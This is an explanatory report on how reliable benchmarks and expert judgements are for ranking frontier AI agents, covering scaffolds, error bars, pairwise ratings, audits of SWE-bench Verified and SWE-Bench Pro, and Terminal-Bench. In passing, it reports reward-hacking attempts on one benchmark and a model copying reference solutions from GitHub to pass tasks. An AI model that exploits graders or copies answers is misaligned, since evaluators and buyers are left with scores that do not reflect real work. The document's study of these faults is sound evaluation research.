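# How reliable benchmarks and expert judgements are for ranking frontier AI models as agents

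## What is being ranked and how a ranking is made

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run programs, edit files, search the web or fill in forms, and that keeps working until it finishes the job or runs out of time. Rankings of agents compare models on agentic capability, which is the ability to finish multi-step tasks by using tools in an environment. The order can change whenever a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a new model. Most rankings use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Others use votes from users who compare two agents, grades that experts give to finished work, or the impressions of people who use the models every day.

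Companies that buy AI use such comparisons to judge whether a system can take over a particular job, and developers and regulators use them to decide whether it is safe to deploy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). Governments also want to know which country is ahead. Tracking the competition with China is one focus of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). Forecasters use rising scores to measure how fast the field is moving. Small differences can matter a lot for these uses. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a reported gain of 3% might be enough to justify adopting a new model.

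### From one task to a leaderboard

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks, one of which is to design an electric aircraft. The agent receives a written brief, a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, and it has up to eight hours. The model reads the record so far and issues a command. The software around it runs the command, adds the result to the record and returns the record to the model for the next command. In this way the agent measures parts with a limited budget of bench tests, writes its own models of the physics, revises the design and flies a few practice flights. It cannot run the simulator that will grade it. After the agent submits its design, that simulator flies the aircraft 34 times, on three missions and under wind and build conditions that the agent never saw.

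The simulator is the grader in this task. In other benchmarks the grader is a set of hidden software tests, a script, another language model or a person. The grader checks what the agent did, which can differ from what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

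Many agent benchmarks grade each attempt as a pass or a fail. A model that passes a task in six attempts out of eight has a pass rate of 75% on that task. The average over all tasks is its score, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. OWE-Bench follows the same procedure with partial credit. Each task has a baseline *b*, which is the result of the starting design, and a ceiling *c*, which is an estimate of the best attainable result. A raw result *r* then becomes

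$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

so that an agent that improves nothing gets 0% and one that reaches the ceiling gets 100%. The fourteen models made eight attempts each at the aircraft, and one design out of the 112, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling. Averaging each model's eight attempts, and then its 26 tasks, gives this order at the top:

| Model | Mean score (%) | 95% interval | Best of eight attempts (%) |
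|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6 | 46.2–63.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2 | 36.5–51.9 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 36.0–47.1 | 58.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2 | 34.3–48.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0 | 30.8–47.2 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32.8 | 27.2–38.3 | 51.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | 24.1–34.1 | 45.6 |

The order depends on how the attempts are summarised. Astra is second on the mean, but Opus narrowly beats it if only the best attempt at each task counts. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best one may care about the last column. For an agent that deals with customers, the chance that every attempt succeeds matters more, and that chance falls quickly as the number of attempts grows. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

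### The model and the system around it

Strictly, a model is a trained language model at a stated reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much it thinks before it acts. It cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold, which many researchers call the harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions. A model running in a scaffold is a system, and an agent benchmark always tests a system, as *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out.

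The distinction matters because changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by more than the gap between neighbouring models. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score on one coding benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Only about 5 points separate second place from fifth in the table above. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that changing the model inside several coding scaffolds reversed their order.

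An evaluator can put every model into one standard scaffold, as Cole and colleagues did, or run each model in the best product available for it. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading products for finding out the most that AI can do. A standard scaffold makes the comparison cleaner, though it may suit one model better than another.

Time limits have a similar effect. On OWE-Bench, Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at an eighth of the normal limit or less, the two tie at a quarter of the limit, and Fable 5.2 leads by 10 points at the full limit. The stated limit can affect scores even when most runs finish early. When Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus apparently paces its work to the deadline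 in its instructions. Fable 5.2's lead over Astra is therefore a finding about one scaffold and one set of time limits.

### Ranks and scores, reliability and validity

Scores on this benchmark are low partly because of how the tasks were chosen, so Fable 5.2's 54.6% does not mean that it can do about half of an engineer's work. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent already got two-thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling, and they kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks. A ranking can still hold if such distortions affect every model about equally. When the researchers scored the same work on the practice cases that the agents could see, scores were 18 points higher on average, but the order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be an identical order). The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which had fitted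 its work unusually closely to the visible cases and would have risen from eighth place to fifth.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In the table, second, third and fourth place are within 3 points of one another, while first place is 10 points ahead.

Reliability is the degree to which a ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under other suitable conditions, such as a second run, different tasks of the same kind or another scaffold. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A very reliable ranking can still be wrong. For example, if a grader is easy to fool, the models that are best at fooling it will rank highest every time. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), rankings from only 15 tasks per benchmark had a correlation of 0.93 with the full rankings, which is evidence of reliability but doesn't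 show whether the full rankings were right.

Validity is also the harder property to establish. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Graders can also fail good work. Anthropic describes a test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

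A common fault in benchmarks is contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers, so that its score partly measures memory. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material makes contamination more likely, and 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused earlier benchmarks or human exams.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated.

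Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting the grader or finding the answer instead of doing the task. Cole and colleagues found attempts at it in 38 of their 2,912 trials, and none of these attempts changed a model's rank.

### When a lead is only chance

Suppose two models each attempt the same 66 tasks once. They get the same result on 46 tasks, so only the other 20 affect their ranking. Model A wins 11 of those and model B wins 9, so A leads by two tasks out of 66, or 3 percentage points.

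To judge that lead, treat the 66 tasks as a random sample from the many similar tasks that somebody could have written. Another sample would have given a somewhat different lead, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models on the same *n* tasks. Let *dᵢ* be A's result minus B's on task *i*: +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, 0 if they agree. With *d̄* as the average of these differences,

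$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2}$$

In the example, the squared deviations add up to 19.94, so the standard error is √(19.94 / (66 × 65)) = 0.068, or 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the lead, from B being 10 points ahead to A being 16 points ahead, so the order is undecided. Similarly, 20 fair coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 9 about 82% of the time. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate and A kept its 3-point lead, the interval would exclude zero after about 1,260 tasks.

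This calculation is called paired because it compares the models task by task. A hard task lowers both models' scores, so its difficulty tends to cancel out in the difference between them. On OWE-Bench, the separate intervals for Fable 5.2 and Astra overlap, and treating the scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks would give Fable 5.2's 10.4-point lead an interval of about −1 to 22. The paired interval is 3.7 to 17.1, entirely above zero, which is strong evidence that Fable 5.2 leads on tasks of this kind under these conditions.

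A leaderboard of fourteen models has 91 pairs to compare. With the usual 5% threshold, four or five pairs would, on average, look different by chance even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by fitting one statistical model to all the scores together.

### What repeated attempts can and cannot fix

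The same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their systems ten times on the same 500 coding tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the system. Wiedmann and colleagues studied agents that had to find and operate specialised scientific models. In 42% of the configurations, rerunning the agent without changing anything altered whether it finished.

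Averaging over more attempts reduces this run-to-run noise. With enough attempts, we would know almost exactly how often A and B pass each of the 66 tasks, but a different 66 might have suited B better. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance of a model's score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Only adding tasks reduces that part, and the tasks must be representative. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

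NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Buyers nearly always care about the second, because their own tasks are not in the benchmark.

How much repeated attempts help varies. On OWE-Bench, scores differ far more between tasks than between attempts, and including the noise between attempts changes the intervals by at most 0.3 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs on many benchmarks and usually found more noise from run to run than from the choice of tasks. Differences in method help reconcile these results. Cole and colleagues had already averaged eight attempts and were computing intervals for single models. Comparing models in pairs removes much of the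 variation in task difficulty, so run-to-run noise makes up more of what remains. When two models have similar scores, a few extra attempts per task are probably worth running.

### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Some work has no clear pass mark. People can still look at two results and pick the one they prefer, and a leaderboard can turn many such choices into ratings. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess, the probability that A beats B is

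$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* stands for a rating. Equal ratings give 50%. If A is 50 points ahead, the expected win rate is 57%, so A still loses 43 comparisons in every 100. At a gap of 400 points the odds are ten to one.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the ratings that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows a common convention and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Chess-style Elo uses the same scale but adjusts the ratings after every game. With the step size in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), when one of two equally rated models wins, it gains 16 points and the other loses 16. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the comparisons together, so the order of the votes makes no difference.

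Only the differences between these ratings have meaning, so centring them on 1,000 or 1,500 gives the same predicted win rates. Reducing each model's strength to one number also loses information, as Wang observes, because the rating mixes a model's direct meetings with a rival and its results against everybody else. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of ratings can represent this cycle. A high rating also does not mean that an agent finishes its tasks, because a voter who sees two failed attempts can still prefer one of them and so raise that agent's rating.

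## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: leaked answers and faulty tests

For about eighteen months, the usual evidence that a company had the best coding agent was its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. For example, the first chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) shows Opus 4.5 scoring highest on this benchmark among the frontier models compared. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. Its audits found faulty tests in both benchmarks, and evidence that models had already seen some of the answers.

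Faults like these distort scores, but they change the order of the models only when they hurt or help some more than others.

### From GitHub issues to 500 tasks

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and a patch, which is the code change a programmer wrote in response. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the patch, and has to write its own patch. It isn't shown the programmer's patch, which serves as the reference solution, or the tests used to grade its work.

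Epoch AI explains that the tests come in two groups. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group already passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit for the task only if every test in both groups passes.

Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular patch, but the benchmark uses them to judge any patch an agent writes for the same issue. As a result, some reject good solutions or accept bad ones. OpenAI knew that tests could reject good solutions when it made the Verified set. It hired 93 professional developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 that they considered sound. Epoch AI later judged the remaining error rate to be "relatively low".

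### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

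The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, serious enough to make them "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the best model or a human. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, which caused many working solutions to fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

One of the faulty tasks, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user had filed an issue complaining that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. If the code marked `a` as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this added a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden test file imports the function by name. If an agent fixes the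 diagrams without creating a function called `get_annotation`, the test file fails to load and the agent fails the task before any test in the file has run.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy has a different fault. The original patch fixed three bugs in one function, and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

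ddkang, in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives names to these two kinds of failure. The post presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of 43 checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task when, and only when, it has the ability that the task is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the grade shows whether the agent really succeeded. The SymPy task lacks task validity, because an able agent has no way of knowing what to do. The pylint task lacks outcome validity, because good work gets a failing grade. ddkang and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known agent benchmarks. Seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven lacked outcome validity, and eight did not disclose known problems. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of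 the time.

### Leaked answers

The issues and patches in SWE-bench are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the consequences in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

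The example shows that leaked answers and faulty tests make each other worse. A capable agent can solve a fair task from its description, so remembering the answer helps little, but if the tests check for something the description leaves out, remembering the answer may be the only reliable way to pass.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only know from training, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

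All three models had memorised parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django task from a short hint. Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the task description and the patch, including the line numbers.

The probe is good evidence that every developer's model was contaminated, but it can't show which developer benefited most. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It also left out reasoning models, and it acknowledged that the three models it chose probably differed in ability. A model that recites a patch after several turns of prompting for it might not recall it when working on the task normally.

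Two other results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which models had to name the file containing a bug from the text of the issue alone. They were right 76% of the time on Verified and 53% on unfamiliar projects. Some of that gap may come from knowing famous projects well rather than from having seen these particular tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated tasks lowers the scores of the ten best entries on the Verified leaderboard by up to 11.8%, and by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours.

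*BenchChecker* also reports that the effect is similar for different scaffolds around the same model, as one would expect if the leak is in the model's training. Contamination is therefore a smaller threat when comparing two scaffolds with the same model than when comparing models from two developers, who may have trained on different data.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the top systems solved older issues more often, as they should if contamination explained their successes. The correlation between an issue's year and the solve rate was only −0.07, with an interval that included zero. This is weak evidence against contamination, since even the newest issues in the benchmark were public long before developers trained the 2025 models. Liu and colleagues treat age as only a rough proxy.

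Developers now check for memorisation themselves, though they publish little about it. In a footnote to its release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of the benchmark (quoted in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). In April 2026, OpenAI put an asterisk with a similar warning beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro. Ganhotra objects that both companies kept reporting the scores.

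### How high an honest score could go

The audit found faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that if no agent could pass those 82 without knowing the answer, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a score well above 84% would be hard to explain. The best models were close to that limit in the spring of 2026. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% as of April 23, averaged over 25 trials.

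The limit is less strict than this calculation suggests, because systems can pass some of the faulty tasks. Liu and colleagues examined the results of the top ten systems on the public leaderboard, task by task. Together, these systems solved 449 of the 500 tasks, leaving 51 that none of them solved. Even if all 51 were among the 82 faulty tasks, at least one system must have passed each of the other 31 faulty tasks.

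Some of these passes could come from memory and others from luck. An agent that follows a project's naming habits will sometimes pick the name the tests require, and OpenAI concedes that some models might create `get_annotation` without being told to. A score slightly above 84% therefore does not prove contamination, and a score of 80% may still include passes that came from memory.

The 82 tasks matter most when scores are close. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% before the audit amounts to 30 tasks. Two models that do equally well on the fair tasks could easily differ by that much because one guessed or remembered more of the missing requirements.

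The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 tasks. Tests that o3 passed repeatedly probably don't reject many good solutions. They may still accept bad ones, and OpenAI did not design its first audit to check for that.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro because it seemed harder and cleaner. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, with fuller written specifications and solutions that often change several files. In OpenAI's contamination probe, leaks were rarer and less serious than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete patch from memory.

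The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before OpenAI's recommendation, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the method. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

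These figures also imply an upper limit on Pro scores. Weak tests do not lower scores, so the calculation excludes the 9.4% of tasks in which the engineers considered them the main fault. That leaves 24.7% of tasks in which a correct solution could fail, and a limit of about 75%. The same calculation using the AI-assisted review gives about 77%. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so agents must have been passing some of the broken tasks by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering them or looking them up.

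*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model with internet access copied the reference solution from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, far more than the gap between leading models.

Other auditors reached different totals, mainly because they counted different things. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66%, but about half of those had problems in the grading software or the test environment. Missing requirements, contradictions, leaked solutions and inadequate tests account for 212 tasks, or 29%, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes only tasks for which an auditor has released specific evidence. It excludes 112 tasks, or 15%, based on a public audit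 by Kim.

### A competitor as auditor

OpenAI sells coding agents, and each of its audits discredited a benchmark on which a rival was doing well. Anthropic had used Verified to show that Opus 4.5 was ahead. The Chinese news report *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (Sina, 2026) accuses OpenAI of a double standard in its headline and dates the retraction of Pro to July 9, just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI. Commenters accused the company of changing the test after losing.

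The faults are real. The best evidence comes from Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. Scale had good reason to defend its benchmark, but its researchers reviewed it with 23 contracted engineers and found hundreds of tasks to repair. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and admitted faults in a benchmark it had created.

OpenAI's commercial interest could more easily have affected what it chose to audit, and when. The first audit started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find faults that hurt OpenAI's model. It would have missed a faulty test that hurt Claude or Gemini on a task where o3 did well. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without the verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the ranking. *One to More, More to One* could exclude only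 one task based on OpenAI's audit of Pro.

Replacing these benchmarks with private ones makes the tasks less likely to leak, but harder for outsiders to check. In February OpenAI recommended its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and reviewers grade the results, as a model for future tests. When it launched GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark, but gave no results for competitors and did not describe how it had vetted the tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) offers an outside alternative, with controls against contamination and 100 new tasks written by practising engineers.

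### Stronger tests and the order of the leaderboard

OpenAI's first audit dealt with correct patches that fail the tests. Researchers have also written additional tests and regraded the entries on the public leaderboards to find incorrect patches that passed.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new tests, which they ran on both the reference patch and the agent's patch. When the two patches behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed an error. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The original test covers only missing values in both variables, so a patch still passes if it crashes when only one variable has them.

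The researchers also repaired the software that reads the test results. Together, the changes exposed 169 wrong patches that had passed on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. As a result, 11 of 45 entries on Verified (24%) and 18 of 44 on Lite (41%) changed rank.

The effect was smaller than it sounds from those percentages. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven tasks and its closest rival, devlo, lost three, so Amazon's lead of 55.0% to 54.2% became a tie at 53.6%. On Lite, no entry moved more than three places.

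A tougher set of tests had a much larger effect. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. Applied to the top 30 entries on Verified as of December 2025, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, almost one in five. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

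The average score fell by 14.6 points. The leading system dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place. The second-placed system moved up to first, and the third fell to eighth. All 30 entries changed position. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82.

The same study shows why counting rank changes can mislead. With the milder UTBoost tests, the average score of these 30 entries fell by 0.7 points and the rankings had a correlation of 0.98, yet 24 entries changed position because their scores were so close that losing a task or two was enough to move them. The correlation of 0.82 is more informative, and it means that the broad order stayed the same but the top places changed.

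New tests can also be unfair. Researchers checked the SWE-ABS tests manually and had to correct those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they followed the reference patch too closely. Leaving out the new tests for those tasks reduces the average loss to 11.2 points and raises the correlation to 0.86, so they don't cause most of the effect. Pro has the same weakness as Verified, with the average score falling by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 of its tasks.

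Removing flawed tasks can instead raise scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to find such tasks. Removing them raised average performance on Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking. This is compatible with the SWE-ABS result because some tests on Verified reject correct solutions and others accept incorrect ones. A published score may therefore be too low or too high, depending on which fault affects a system more.

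### How much of an order there was to lose

Even before anyone corrected the tests, the top systems on the leaderboard were too close to rank reliably. In Liu and colleagues' data, the two leading systems each solved 396 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their order. Liu and colleagues also compared neighbouring entries in the top 30, task by task, and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. The data support only two or three broad groups, depending on the statistical rule used.

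They doubt that faulty tasks are the main reason for this. Before these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. The annotators expected 49% of the tasks that all ten systems solve to take less than 15 minutes, but only 14% of the tasks that none of them solve. If broken tests caused most of the shared failures, people would have no particular reason to expect those tasks to take longer. The systems apparently have similar scores mainly because they have similar abilities.

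The stronger tests therefore changed a ranking that was largely due to chance, so the change is only limited evidence about the systems themselves. The system that fell from first to fifth may write less careful patches, but a different sample of tasks could also have moved it.

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro gives more direct evidence of which faults affect the ranking. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had corrected. Before the correction, 18 of these tasks had defeated every system they tried, so those faults lowered all the scores together. At least one system had passed each of the other nine, so some of those faults may have lowered certain systems' scores more than others and affected the ranking.

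The old grading software also treated systems unequally. It could not grade a patch that edited certain test data files, even when a correct solution had to edit them. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way.

On the repaired benchmark, which keeps 642 of the tasks and blocks access to the internet, the best systems solve nearly everything. Dan and colleagues also report results on 51 hard tasks from the same set. These are seven of their eleven systems:

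| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks (%) | 95% interval | 51 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.4–99.8 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1 | 98.0–99.6 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5 | 96.0–98.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9 | 95.2–98.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9 | 92.9–96.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2 | 91.4–94.9 | 88.2 |
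| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2 | 84.4–89.6 | 52.9 |

Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 by two tasks out of 642, and Dan and colleagues say that such small differences at the top "are not capability differences". Lower in the ranking, the order depends on which tasks are included. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Sonnet 5 on the full set but trails it by 29 points on the hard tasks. The researchers chose those tasks partly because several models had failed them, so they are a biased sample of difficult tasks. Blocking the internet does not rule out memorisation, since all the original fixes were public before the developers trained these models.

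### Patches that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

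The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they would have accepted only 68% of them this time. Even when that 68% is counted as full marks, the agents scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again, so the gap may reflect how people used these agents more than what the agents could do.

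The same maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. OpenAI's long list of unfair tests would suggest more, but OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. The maintainers reviewed patches from older models, which also failed many ordinary tasks. With only 27 issues, the true share with an acceptable failed patch could be as high as 19%.

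Reviewers also found clearly more code-quality problems in GPT-5's patches than in those of the Claude models. A team that plans to maintain the code for years could reasonably rank a Claude model above GPT-5, even if both passed the same number of tests.

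## Terminal-Bench: test machines, cheating and scores run by developers

The faults in SWE-bench's tasks affect anyone who runs them, but a score also depends on the test machine, the time allowed, the rules against cheating and the tester's stake in the result. Terminal-Bench, developed by Stanford, the Laude Institute and outside contributors, has had trouble with all four.

### The tasks and their versions

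A terminal is a window in which a user controls a computer by typing commands. In one Terminal-Bench task, which the evaluation company Vals AI uses as its example, the agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and the classifier must be at least 62% accurate on a private set of reviews. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a small computer), a set of tests and a reference solution. The agent works inside the container and gets credit only if its result passes every test.

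The benchmark started in 2025 with 80 tasks. Version 2.0 had 89, and version 2.1 repaired 28 of those in May 2026. By then many tasks were saturated and the scores were close together, so the Terminal-Bench team wrote version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks. The team compared six systems on both versions. The systems scored between 74.6% and 83.8% on 2.1, and between 14.3% and 33.8% on 3.0. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points, and Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth. Version 3.0 also covers more kinds of work, so the two versions don't measure quite the same ability.

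Version 4.0 dropped eight of the 74 tasks. Two were saturated, which the Terminal-Bench team defines as every class of model in every current family solving the task in all five attempts. The other six were dropped because models refused them, their solutions were public or they had unresolved faults. That left 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and changes only the grading.

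### Memory and time limits

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its machines. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company's system shut down any container that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated short overruns.

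Anthropic measured the effect by running the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six setups, from strict enforcement to no limit. Machine errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended amount, the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while machine errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory was helping the agent solve tasks. From the strictest setup to the most generous, success rose by 6 points, and an increase that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

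In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a strict memory limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Both approaches work under a generous limit, but a strict one favours the second.

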